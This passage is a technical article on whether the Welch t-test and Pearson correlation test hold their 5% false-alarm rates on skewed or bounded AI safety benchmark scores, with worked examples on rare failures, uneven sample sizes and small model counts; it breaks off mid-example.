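# Do the Welch and Pearson Tests Keep Their Error Rates on AI Safety Benchmark Scores?

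## The two tests, the scores they are applied to, and what it means for a test to be calibrated

An AI safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks that researchers use to measure how often an AI model does something harmful, such as explaining how to make a poison or obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Each response gets a score, and the model's result is the average of those scores. Researchers often use these results to ask whether one model is safer than another and whether more capable models are also safer.

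The Welch test addresses the first question by comparing two means, and the Pearson test addresses the second by checking whether two quantities rise and fall together. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. Both tests come from a theory of normally distributed data, but safety scores are not normally distributed, so a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate may have a higher or lower one in practice.

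### Prompts and models as sampling units

When a researcher compares two models, the sampling unit is the prompt. A benchmark of 300 prompts represents all the requests of that kind someone could write, and each prompt gives one observation per model. When a researcher tests whether capability correlates with safety, the sampling unit is the model. Even if a model answers 500 prompts, it contributes only one point to the correlation, made up of its capability score and its safety score.

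The two sample sizes, items and models, can therefore be very different even within one project. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through tools). The benchmarks had between 44 and 571 items. The number of models was 5 on one benchmark and 18 on the three that most models completed. It reached 41 only in a part of the analysis that left those benchmarks out.

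Adding prompts makes each model's score more precise, but a correlation over seven models still has only seven points. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety scores, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They used Spearman's correlation, which works on ranks, but small samples have the same effect on Pearson's.

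Both tests also assume that observations are independent. Models come in families, so their scores may not be. OpenAI made 6 of the 22 models in that study's main panel, and dropping a single developer could move the +0.02 to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that model comparisons usually reuse the same prompts for every model, whereas the Welch test treats the two sets of scores as separate samples. If both models tend to do badly on the same prompts, the difference between their average scores varies less than the Welch formula assumes, and the test rejects too rarely.

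### The shapes that safety scores take

The simplest score is pass or fail, recorded as 1 or 0. The mean of these scores determines their variance. If a model passes a share p of prompts, its scores have variance p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. Arawjo built artificial score distributions to imitate AI evaluations, with pass rates ranging from 2% to 98%.

Other benchmarks give partial credit. AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out, scores each task by the fraction of its grading criteria that the agent met, so meeting three of four gives 0.75. Wang and colleagues subtract the average from 1 to get a safety score. A third format is a rating from 1 to 5, often from another language model acting as judge. Some of Arawjo's artificial ratings cluster near the bottom or top of the scale, and others form two separate clusters.

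When a model refuses most requests and occasionally complies in full, its harmfulness scores should include many zeros and a few high values. In Arawjo's version of this distribution, 70% of the scores are exactly 0 and the rest are spread between 0 and 1. A mirror-image version has 70% of the scores at exactly 1.

All of these shapes describe prompt scores, which the Welch test uses, whereas the Pearson test uses model averages. Averaging smooths out much of this, but it can't help when a model gets the highest or lowest possible score on every prompt. On one jailbreak (a prompt template meant to get round a model's safety training), Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 22 models refused every request, so all 11 had the same, perfect score. Averaging over three templates removed this ceiling.

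### The Welch test

The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, which the test tries to reject. For the Welch test it is that both models have the same mean score over the whole population of prompts. Write x̄ for a sample mean, n for the number of prompts and s² for the sample variance (the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by n−1). The test statistic is the difference in means divided by its estimated standard error:

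$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

The researcher compares t with a t-distribution, a bell curve whose tails are heavier than the normal curve's. Its degrees of freedom, ν, set how heavy: the lower ν is, the further from zero t must lie before the test rejects. The Welch-Satterthwaite formula estimates ν from the data:

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

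In an invented example, model A scores 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 on six prompts, and model B scores 1.0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 on five other prompts.

- The means are 0.95 and 0.70, and the variances are 0.007 and 0.065.
- The standard error is √(0.007/6 + 0.065/5) = 0.119, so t = 0.25/0.119 = 2.10.
- The second formula gives ν = 4.7. At that value a two-sided 5% test rejects only if t is beyond ±2.62.

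So the test does not reject the null hypothesis. The p-value, which is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if that hypothesis is true, is about 0.09.

Student's older t-test pools the two variances into one estimate. On the same eleven scores it gives t = 2.28 with 9 degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 2.26, so it rejects. Pooling makes the test reject too often when the smaller sample has the larger variance, as it does here. Derrick, Toher and White (2016), in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*, simulated normal data with equal means, taking 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1 and 5 observations with a standard deviation of 2. Student's test rejected in 29.5% of the runs and the Welch test in 5.2%. Using Welch's t with Student's degrees of freedom gave 11.8%, so both parts of Welch's correction matter. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists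 Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, argue from similar results that researchers should use the Welch test routinely, without first checking whether the variances are equal.

### The Pearson test

Now each observation is a model, with a capability score x and a safety score y. The sample correlation r runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

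$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The null hypothesis is that the correlation in the population of models is zero. To test it, the researcher converts r into

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution with n−2 degrees of freedom.

Suppose five models have capability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 and safety scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The products of the deviations add up to 8, and the squared deviations add up to 1,000 and 0.10, so r = 8/√100 = 0.80. Then t = 0.80 × √3 / 0.60 = 2.31. With 3 degrees of freedom the cutoff is 3.18, so the test does not reject the hypothesis of no correlation (p is about 0.10). Even a correlation as high as 0.80 is not significant with five models, because r has to pass 0.88. The threshold falls to 0.47 with 18 models and 0.31 with 41.

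The formula for t includes n, so miscounting the sampling units can change whether a correlation counts as significant. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages and reports r = −0.47 between accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test and the success rate of attacks, over 100 model-language combinations. With n = 100, t is −5.3, far past any usual cutoff, but with n = 10, the number of models, the same r gives t = −1.5, which is nowhere near significant. Neither value is quite right, because the 100 points are not 100 independent models but the languages do add some information. Once the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03.

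### Error rates, coverage and power

A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which means finding a difference or correlation that does not exist. The Type I error rate is how often this happens over repeated samples. The nominal level is the rate the researcher aims for, nearly always 5%. A test is calibrated if its actual rate is close to the nominal level, liberal if the rate is higher, and conservative if it is lower.

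The actual and nominal error rates both refer to a single, specified test. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that the rate is inflated only if the actual rate for a given inference exceeds the nominal rate for that same inference. Someone who runs 20 independent, calibrated tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection. This is a reason to correct for the number of tests, but it isn't evidence that the Welch or Pearson test is miscalibrated.

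The equivalent property for a confidence interval is coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. In the Welch example, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.25 ± 2.62 × 0.119, or −0.06 to 0.56. It contains zero, which is equivalent to the test not rejecting. If such intervals cover the true difference only 90% of the time, the matching 5% test has an actual error rate of 10%.

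Power is the probability that a test rejects when the null hypothesis is false, and it depends on the size of the real effect. A calibrated test can have little power. For example, a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time is perfectly calibrated at the 5% level, but its power is only 5%. A liberal test, on the other hand, can look powerful because it rejects too often. On pass-or-fail scores in Arawjo's simulations, one resampling method for intervals (the Bayesian bootstrap) detected 53% of real differences, while a more conservative formula detected 20%. But the resampling method also gave false positives in 28% of the cases where there was no difference. The tutorial *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) warns readers to interpret power with caution when a test does not hold its nominal level.

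In machine learning, "calibrated" also commonly describes predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated in this sense if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses the word this way in its title. A test can be calibrated even when the model it is applied to gives badly calibrated probabilities.

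The usual standard for how close a test's actual error rate must be to its nominal level comes from the psychologist James Bradley. *Nonrobustness in Z, t, and F tests at large sample sizes* (Bradley, 1980) accepts an actual rate between half and one and a half times the nominal level, so a 5% test passes if its true rate is between 2.5% and 7.5%. A test that passes can still produce nearly 50% more false alarms than its user expects. Bradley called this the "most liberal criterion the writer could bring himself to take seriously", since doubling the tolerance would accept a test that never rejects. The paper also gives a stricter band of 4% to 6%.

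### How a simulation measures an error rate, and how precisely

Researchers estimate a test's actual error rate by simulation, because they don't know whether the null hypothesis is true for a real benchmark. For the Welch test, they make it true by choosing two score distributions with the same mean. They then draw a sample from each, run the test and record whether p is 0.05 or less, which counts as a rejection. They repeat this many times with fresh random draws. The share of repetitions in which the test rejects estimates its Type I error rate. If the means differ instead, the same share estimates power.

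That estimate has sampling error of its own, known as Monte Carlo error. With R repetitions and a true rejection rate p, its standard error is √(p(1−p)/R). For a rate of 5% this gives:

| Repetitions | Standard error (percentage points) | Range that holds about 95% of estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1.3 | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| 1,900 | 0.5 | 4.0% to 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

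Derrick and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions for each setting, and so did Bradley for two-sample tests. Arawjo used 300 for comparisons of two models. With 300 repetitions, the estimated error rates of a perfectly calibrated test scatter across the whole of Bradley's band, so a single estimate of 7% is hardly evidence of miscalibration. Averages over many settings are much more reliable because the errors largely cancel. The worst result in a large sweep is much less reliable, because about 3 in every 100 settings would show a rate above 7.5% at 300 repetitions even if the true rate were exactly 5% everywhere, and the worst result would be one of those. Authors often don't report this uncertainty. The 2017 tutorial reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found that 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors.

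## Theory of the Welch test when scores are not normal

The Welch test becomes correct in large samples, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The sample size needed depends on that shape and can be thousands of prompts on benchmarks where models rarely fail. In this section, a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, so a model's mean score is its failure rate and lower is safer.

### Why the test becomes correct in large samples

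The central limit theorem makes the difference between two sample means approximately normal once both samples are large, even if every score is 0 or 1. Each sample variance s² is also consistent, meaning that it approaches the true variance σ² as the number of prompts grows. So under the null hypothesis, the numerator of Welch's t is approximately normal with mean zero, and the denominator approaches the numerator's true standard deviation. The degrees of freedom also grow, which lowers the cutoff towards 1.96, and the error rate therefore approaches 5%.

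This argument requires independent scores with finite variances. Scores between 0 and 1 always meet the variance condition, since their variance cannot exceed 0.25. The two variances don't have to be equal.

But this result only describes a limit. For any given pair of score distributions, the error rate stays close to 5% once there are enough prompts, but the number needed can differ from pair to pair. *On the T-test* (Novak, 2020) criticizes textbooks for skipping this point and treating a large sample as enough by itself.

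### How skewness ties the sample mean to the sample variance

The skewness of a distribution is γ = E(x − μ)³/σ³, where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. It is positive when the rare values are the high ones. For example, if failures are scored 1 and successes 0, a failure rate of 2% gives a skewness of about 6.9.

The t-distribution relies on the sample mean and sample variance being independent, which they are when the data are normal. When the data are skewed, their covariance is γσ³/n. A sample that misses the rare failures has a mean and a variance that are both too low, so t is a large negative deviation divided by a small standard error. A sample with too many failures has a high mean and a high variance, which keeps t small. The t statistic is therefore skewed in the opposite direction from the data, and according to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014),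 its skewness is twice as large as that of the sample mean.

The same source shows that this fades slowly in tests of a single mean. For an exponential distribution, whose skewness is only 2, it takes more than 4,578 observations to bring the actual error rate in each nominal 2.5% tail between 2.25% and 2.75%.

In a comparison of two models, both samples have this problem, and the two distortions push t in opposite directions. If the samples differ in size, the smaller one's distortion is usually larger, because that sample contributes most of the standard error. *For Unequal Samples of Skewed Data* (Wein and Schmeidler, 2015) illustrates this with pass-or-fail data in which both groups have a true success rate of 10%. It compares a sample of 20 with samples of 20, 40 and 400. At equal sizes, the Welch test errs equally often in both directions. As the second sample grows, false findings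 that the sample of 20 has the lower mean become more common. This happens because a sample of 20 contains no successes 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), which makes its variance zero. Against a sample of 400, the test then almost always rejects, although the intended rate in that direction is 2.5%.

Wein and Schmeidler add that, besides producing false rejections, the test has very little power in the other direction. With a small sample of safety scores, it would therefore be hard to show that a model is *less* safe.

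### The leading error term

An Edgeworth expansion refines the central limit theorem by adding correction terms for skewness, kurtosis and so on. Zhou and Dinh (2004), in *Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for the One- and Two-Sample Problems*, derive the first such term for Welch's statistic. Write κ for the skewness of the difference between the two sample means:

$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma_1\sigma_1^3/n_1^2 - \gamma_2\sigma_2^3/n_2^2}{\left(\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2\right)^{3/2}}$$

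With Φ for the normal distribution function and φ for its density, the chance that t falls at or below x is, when the null hypothesis is true,

$$P(t \le x) \approx \Phi(x) + \frac{\kappa}{6}\,(2x^2+1)\,\varphi(x)$$

Their proof expands t around the true variances and finds its first three moments. Because the sample means and variances are correlated, t has a mean of −κ/2 instead of 0 and a skewness of −2κ. Substituting these values into the general Edgeworth formula gives the factor (κ/6)(2x² + 1).

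The correction is about 0.085κ at x = ±1.96. If κ is 0.1, the test wrongly finds the first mean lower 3.3% of the time and wrongly finds it higher 1.7% of the time, instead of 2.5% each. These two errors cancel, so the total error rate stays at 5% to this order of accuracy. The remaining error in the total rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the error in each tail shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

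In *Beyond Normality*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same term for online experiments and show that the total error rate can be acceptable even when the rates in the two directions are very different. They drew two groups, one five times as large as the other, from real data on how many videos a platform's users publish. A few prolific users make these counts very skewed (γ is about 15). With 9,000 users in total, the test rejected in one direction 5.0% of the time and in the other 1.2%. The total of 6.2% would pass Bradley's criterion of 2.5% to 7.5%, although false alarms were about four times as common in one direction as in the other. They calculate that about 35,000 users are needed to bring the rate in each direction within one percentage point of 2.5%.

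The numerator of κ shows when the problem goes away. If both models have the same score distribution and answer the same number of prompts, its two terms are equal and κ is zero. If the distributions are the same but the sample sizes are not, κ simplifies to

$$\kappa = \gamma\,\frac{n_2-n_1}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2 (n_1+n_2)}}$$

Zhou and Dinh found the same pattern in simulations. When they drew two samples of 25 from nearly identical distributions with a skewness of about 24, the 95% interval covered the true difference 96.9% of the time. Coverage fell to 91.6% when the second sample had 100 observations. It fell to 71.5%, an error rate of 28.5%, when both samples had 25 observations but one distribution had a skewness of 96 and the other 3.

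They conclude that the ordinary interval is "quite satisfactory" while the estimated size of κ stays below 0.3. This rule offers limited protection, because at a true κ of 0.3 the formula already gives an error rate of 5% in one tail, twice the intended 2.5%, and zero in the other. Estimates of κ are also far too low in small samples, which seldom contain the extreme values that create the skewness. In the simulation with 71.5% coverage, the true κ is about 19, but the estimate was 0.57.

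The theorem of Gong and colleagues doesn't cover most safety scores, including pass-or-fail marks and 1-to-5 ratings. It relies on Cramér's condition, a smoothness requirement that no distribution with finitely many possible values meets. Zhou, Tsao and Qin (2003), in *New Intervals for the Difference Between Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, found a rounding error for pass-or-fail marks of the same order as the skewness term. The error arises because the number of failures is always whole, so t jumps from one possible value to the next. Unlike the skewness term, this error doesn't have to cancel between the tails.

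### Pass-or-fail scores cannot have unequal variances under the null

If two models have the same failure rate on pass-or-fail prompts, their scores have the same distribution. So when the null hypothesis is true, the two sets of scores have equal variance and skewness.

This removes the main reason for preferring the Welch test to Student's. Pooling the variances is then legitimate, and it makes better use of the data. (Confidence intervals are another matter, because the true difference may not be zero and the variances may then differ.)

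It also follows that, with pass-or-fail scores, κ is zero when two models are tested on equal numbers of prompts and nonzero when the numbers differ. With graded scores, two models can have the same mean but quite different distributions, so κ can be nonzero even when the numbers are equal. The three examples below cover these cases in order, and in each one both models have a true mean of 0.02.

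### Fifty pass-or-fail prompts per model: too few rejections

Suppose both models fail 2% of the time and each answers 50 prompts. The number of failures in a sample follows a binomial distribution:

| Failures in 50 prompts | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.4% |
| 1 | 37.2% |
| 2 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% |

If one model has no failures and the other has three, the difference is 0.06 and the standard error is 0.034, so t = 1.77. The degrees of freedom are 49 and the cutoff is 2.01, so the test does not reject. With four failures against none, t = 2.06 and the test rejects. If the better model has one failure, the test rejects only if the other has at least seven, which almost never happens.

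The error rate is therefore 2 × 0.364 × 0.018, or about 1.3%. The test is conservative, as one might expect when κ is zero and few outcomes are possible.

In 13% of comparisons, neither model fails. Both variances are then zero and t is 0/0, so there is no p-value. Zhou and colleagues handled this problem by adding half a failure and half a pass to each sample. The 1.3% rejection rate counts the undefined cases as non-rejections, and excluding them raises it to 1.5%.

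### 500 prompts against 50: an error rate of 36%

In the next example, one model answers 500 prompts and the other 50, and the true failure rate is still 2% for both. Sample sizes this uneven are unlikely when two models answer the same benchmark, but they can arise when a researcher compares a large category of prompts with a small one.

The smaller sample has no failures 36.4% of the time. Its estimated variance is then exactly zero, and the whole standard error comes from the larger sample. A typical larger sample has 10 failures, which gives

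$$t = \frac{0.02 - 0}{\sqrt{0.0196/499}} = 3.19$$

The p-value is about 0.0015. Even four failures in the larger sample are enough for the test to reject, since t is then 2.01 and the cutoff is 1.96. At least four occur 99% of the time, so the test rejects in about 36% of all comparisons. Nearly all of these rejections favor the model with fewer prompts as the safer one.

Welch's correction of the degrees of freedom does not help. Derrick and colleagues show that as one sample's variance approaches zero, the degrees of freedom approach n − 1 for the *other* sample. Here that is 499, so the test's cutoff is nearly as low as it can be, even though the problem comes from the sample of 50. After 50 passes in a row, the calculation in effect sets the failure rate to exactly zero, but a model with a failure rate of 5.8% would still produce such a run one time in twenty.

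The pooled Student test performs much better on the same data. With 10 failures against none, it spreads the larger sample's variance over both groups, which gives a standard error of 0.0198 and t = 1.01. Over all possible samples, its error rate is about 4%. As Wein and Schmeidler found, nearly all of its errors are in the opposite direction, with the test rejecting when the small sample has too many failures.

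The skewness formula predicts the right direction for the error here but not the right size. The true κ is −0.83 (taking the larger sample first), which would put the inflated tail at 9.5% and the other at −4.5%, an impossible probability, so the expansion is not valid here. Correcting the p-value with skewness estimated from the data would make the error worse. The sample of 50 shows no variance and hence no skewness, so the estimate of κ uses skewness from only the larger sample and comes out at about +0.31. This has the wrong sign, so the correction would make the p-value even smaller.

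For these sample sizes, the test's error rate is higher when the failure rate is 1.2% than when it is 2%. It rises to about 47% because the smaller sample more often has no failures, while the larger one still usually has at least four.

### Steady scores against all-or-nothing scores: equal sizes do not help

The last example again uses 50 prompts per model, but with graded harm scores. One model gives slightly harmful answers to every prompt, with scores spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.03. The other scores 1 on 2% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Both have a true mean of 0.02, so the null hypothesis is true.

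In 36.4% of comparisons the second model never scores 1, so its sample mean and variance are both zero. The steady model's mean is close to 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.0008, so t is around 24 and the p-value is nearly zero. When the second model scores 1 at least once, its variance is large enough to prevent rejection unless it scores 1 six or more times (0.05% of the time). The overall error rate is again about 36%.

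Switching to Student's test makes no difference, because the two t statistics are identical when the sample sizes are equal. The researcher also cannot see the problem in the data, because fifty zeros look like excellent evidence of safety and a t of 24 looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference.

The Welch test is meant to compare means, and here the means are equal, so its null hypothesis is true. Equality of means may not be the right null hypothesis for two models this different, since someone might reasonably prefer constant mild harm to rare severe harm, or the reverse.

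### The expected number of rare outcomes matters more than the number of prompts

Both large error rates arise because a sample can miss a rare outcome entirely. If the outcome has probability p, a sample of n prompts misses it with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The product np is the expected number of rare outcomes in the sample. It was 1 in each sample of 50, so the probability of missing the outcome was about e^(−1), or 37%.

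Novak proves a version of this for the test of a single mean. If n grows while p shrinks so that np stays fixed at λ, the distribution of the t statistic approaches that of (λ − K)/√K, not a normal distribution. Here K is a Poisson count with mean λ, and the sign of the expression depends on the direction of the skew. The expression is infinite when K is zero, which happens with probability e^(−λ) however large n is.

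So the test does no better with 5,000 prompts and a rare outcome that has a probability of 0.02% than with 50 prompts and a probability of 2%. If the steady model's scores shrink in the same proportion, the error rate is still about 37%.

More prompts do help when the rate stays fixed, because the expected count rises. For the steady and the all-or-nothing model, with the rare score still at 2%, the binomial distribution gives these error rates:

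| Prompts per model | Expected scores of 1 | All-or-nothing model wrongly found safer | Wrongly found less safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 36.4% | 0.05% | 36% |
| 250 | 5 | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.9% | 1.2% | 6% |

At 250 prompts, the second model nearly always scores 1 at least once, but the error rate is still 13%. The test now also rejects when there are only one or two scores of 1 instead of the expected five, because the sample variance is too small in those cases as well. At 1,000 prompts, the total error rate looks acceptable, but four out of five false alarms favour the model with rare, severe failures.

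The skewness formula leads to the same conclusion. For a rare outcome, the skewness γ is about 1/√p, so γ/√n is about 1/√(np) and depends only on np, the expected number of rare outcomes. According to the formula, when the other model's scores vary little, np must be about 70 to keep each tail within one percentage point of 2.5%. At a failure rate of 2%, this means roughly 3,500 prompts.

### What a bounded scale rules out

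Safety scores have a lowest and a highest possible value, which rules out one serious problem but not all extreme behaviour. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that no useful test of a mean exists if the data may come from any distribution with a finite mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) gives the result for one-sided hypotheses, where a test whose error rate never exceeds 5% for any of these distributions has at most 5% power against every alternative, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

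The reason is that a very rare, very large value can move the mean without showing up in the sample. Suppose a value of 5,000 occurs once in 10,000 draws. It adds 0.5 to the mean, but 99.5% of samples of size 50 don't contain it, and no procedure can detect its effect from those samples.

When scores lie between 0 and 1, the same rare event adds at most 0.0001 to the mean, so the argument fails. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that confidence intervals for a mean can sensibly be required to hold for every distribution only when outcomes are bounded. Valid procedures exist for bounded outcomes. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) discusses one that Vlassis and Thomas proved valid in 2026, and exact tests cover pass-or-fail scores.

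None of this guarantees that the t-test keeps its error rate. Canay (2021) proves this for the one-sample test in *Uniformity of the t-Test*, using scores between −1 and 1. Each score equals p with probability 1−p and −(1−p) with probability p, so the true mean is zero. With probability (1−p)ⁿ, all n observations equal p. The sample mean is then positive and the sample variance is zero, so the test rejects the true hypothesis that the mean is zero. For any n, this probability approaches 1 as p approaches 0. With 1,000 observations, a p of about 0.0001 gives an error rate of at least 90%.

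The example of the steady model and the all-or-nothing model extends this result to two samples. If the rare score has a probability of 0.01% instead of 2%, and the steady model's scores are correspondingly lower, the Welch test with 50 prompts per model rejects a true null hypothesis 99.5% of the time. So for any fixed number of prompts, there is some pair of bounded score distributions for which the test rejects a true null hypothesis almost every time.

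Canay traces the one-sample failure to uncontrolled skewness, but requiring symmetric distributions does not fix it. Romano (2004), in *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems*, shows that no single sample size is large enough to bring the error rate close to its nominal level for all symmetric distributions on a fixed bounded range. Limiting how extreme values can be relative to the standard deviation does fix the problem. Canay's version caps the average of |x − μ|^(2+δ)/σ^(2+δ) for some δ above zero. Under such a cap, the one-sample test's worst error rate approaches 5% as n grows.

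Scores between 0 and 1 meet this condition if their standard deviation σ stays above a fixed minimum. No score is more than 1 from the mean μ, so the average of |x − μ|³/σ³ is at most 1/σ. A benchmark on which models fail between 20% and 80% of the time has a σ of at least 0.4, and a few hundred prompts per model are more than enough. The guarantee weakens when nearly all of a model's scores are 0 or nearly all are 1, because σ is then small.

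Novak concludes from the worst cases that researchers should not use the t-test in its present form without first checking that the normal approximation applies. This advice is harsh for scores in the middle of the scale, where the test works well. It is more convincing for models that almost never fail, because a sample without failures has an estimated σ of zero, and researchers can't tell from it how small the true σ is.

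## Theory of the Pearson test when scores are not normal

When capability and safety are independent, the Pearson test's error rate is close to 5% for most score distributions, and exactly 5% if either variable is normal. When the two are uncorrelated but related in some other way, the error rate can take almost any value, and adding more models to the sample does not bring it to 5%.

### Independence and zero correlation

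Capability and safety are independent if a model's capability carries no information about its safety. They are uncorrelated if the straight line that best predicts safety from capability is flat. Independence implies zero correlation, but two variables can be strongly dependent and still be uncorrelated.

Suppose the weakest models are safe because they can't carry out harmful requests, the strongest are safe because they recognize and refuse them, and those in between are the least safe. Let capability x be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with safety equal to 0.5 + 0.5((x − 50)/50)². Capability then determines safety completely, but the correlation is zero because the fall in safety over the lower half of the range cancels the rise over the upper half.

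If two variables are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so the theory behind the test can treat them as the same hypothesis. With other data, a researcher has to decide whether to interpret a rejection as evidence against zero correlation or only against independence. In the example, rejecting independence would be correct, but concluding that more capable models tend to be safer would be a false positive.

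### Under independence, r has the right mean and variance

We subtract the mean from the capability scores and divide the differences by the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives values aᵢ that add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 1. Doing the same with the safety scores gives bᵢ, and r is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ.

Under independence, each of the n! ways to pair the observed capability scores with the observed safety scores is equally likely. Over all these pairings:

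- A given model's b is on average 0, and its b² is on average 1/n.
- For two different models, the product of their b values is on average −1/(n(n−1)), because all the b values add up to zero.

So r has a mean of 0. The products aᵢaⱼ for different models add up to −1, which gives the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^2 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} a_i a_j = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{n-1}$$

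This argument does not depend on the shape of either distribution, and normal data give the same mean and variance. E. J. G. Pitman published a correlation test based on such pairings in 1937, for samples from any population. In *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, he motivates such tests by observing that the central limit theorem often, but not always, justifies assuming normality.

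The shape does affect the higher moments. Jaffrey and Dushkoff (2020), in *Derivation of Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation*, work these out exactly. Their third moment simplifies to

$$E[r^3] = \frac{g_x\, g_y}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

where g is the skewness of each set of observed scores. For normal data the third moment is zero. Because the formula multiplies the two skewnesses, lopsided safety scores have no effect on it if the capability scores are symmetric.

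Kurtosis works in a similar way. It is the average of (x − μ)⁴/σ⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values account for more of the spread. Jaffrey and Dushkoff's formula for the fourth moment can be rearranged into the normal value, 3/(n²−1), plus a term proportional to (Kₓ − k)(K_y − k). Kₓ and K_y are the kurtosis values of the two sets of scores, and k = 3(n−1)/(n+1) is the average kurtosis of a normal sample of size n. The extra term is zero if either set of scores has kurtosis k.

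### One normal variable is enough

The t-distribution used in the Pearson test is exact if one variable is normal and independent of the other. If the safety scores are normal, centring and scaling them gives a random direction in n−1 dimensions. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the one given by the capability scores. Because every direction is equally likely for the safety scores, the angle has the same distribution whatever the capability scores are.

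Hogben (1968), in *The Distribution of the Sample Correlation Coefficient With One Variable Fixed*, derives the distribution of r when one variable is fixed and the other has normal errors. When the true slope is zero, this distribution is the same as for two independent normal variables, which Hogben notes was already well known. Either variable can be the normal one, so if capability is normally distributed across models and independent of safety, the Pearson test is exact even when many safety scores are 100%.

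Problems remain when both variables are skewed or heavy-tailed and there are few models. In an extreme case, nine of ten models have the same capability and one is far more capable, while nine have the same safety score and one is far safer. If capability and safety are independent, the same model is the outlier in both with probability 1/10, and r is then 1. Otherwise r is −1/9. So r has mean 0 and variance 1/9, as the theory requires, but the test rejects 10% of the time, always reporting a positive correlation, for which the intended rate is 2.5%. If the outlying safety score were low instead of high, all the false correlations would be negative.

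For any fixed pair of distributions with finite variances, this kind of error shrinks toward zero as the number of models grows, because √n·r approaches a standard normal distribution when the two variables are independent.

### The variance of r under dependence

Now let capability X and safety Y be uncorrelated but possibly dependent, and measure both from their population means. In large samples, the sample variances are close to the true ones and the error from estimating the means is negligible, so

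$$\sqrt{n}\,r \approx \frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum X_iY_i}{\sqrt{E[X^2]\,E[Y^2]}}$$

The products XᵢYᵢ have a mean of zero, because the correlation is zero, and a variance of E[X²Y²]. By the central limit theorem, √n·r is therefore approximately normal with variance

$$\tau^2 = \frac{E[X^2Y^2]}{E[X^2]\,E[Y^2]}$$

If X and Y are independent, the numerator equals the denominator and the ratio is 1. The Pearson test always assumes a ratio of 1, since it estimates the variance of each variable but not the variance of their products. Its long-run error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable lies further from zero than 1.96/τ:

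| Variance ratio τ² | Long-run error rate of a 5% test |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 1.2 | 7.4% |
| 1.5 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 3 | 25.8% |

The error rate stays within Bradley's band of 2.5% to 7.5% when the ratio is between about 0.76 and 1.21. DiCiccio and Romano (2015) prove in *Robust Permutation Tests for Correlation and Regression Coefficients* that the ratio can take any value from zero to infinity for uncorrelated variables. In the U-shaped example, where the least and most capable models are the safest, the ratio is 11/7 and the error rate is 11.8%.

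The ratio is above 1 when models that are far from average in capability also tend to be far from average in safety, in either direction. Both variables can have ordinary distributions when this happens, so checking each one separately won't reveal the problem.

### Why more models do not help

Suppose half of all models score 0, the average, on both capability and safety. Each of the others scores +1 or −1 on capability and +1 or −1 on safety, with the two signs independent. The correlation is zero, but the variables are dependent because a model with average capability always has average safety.

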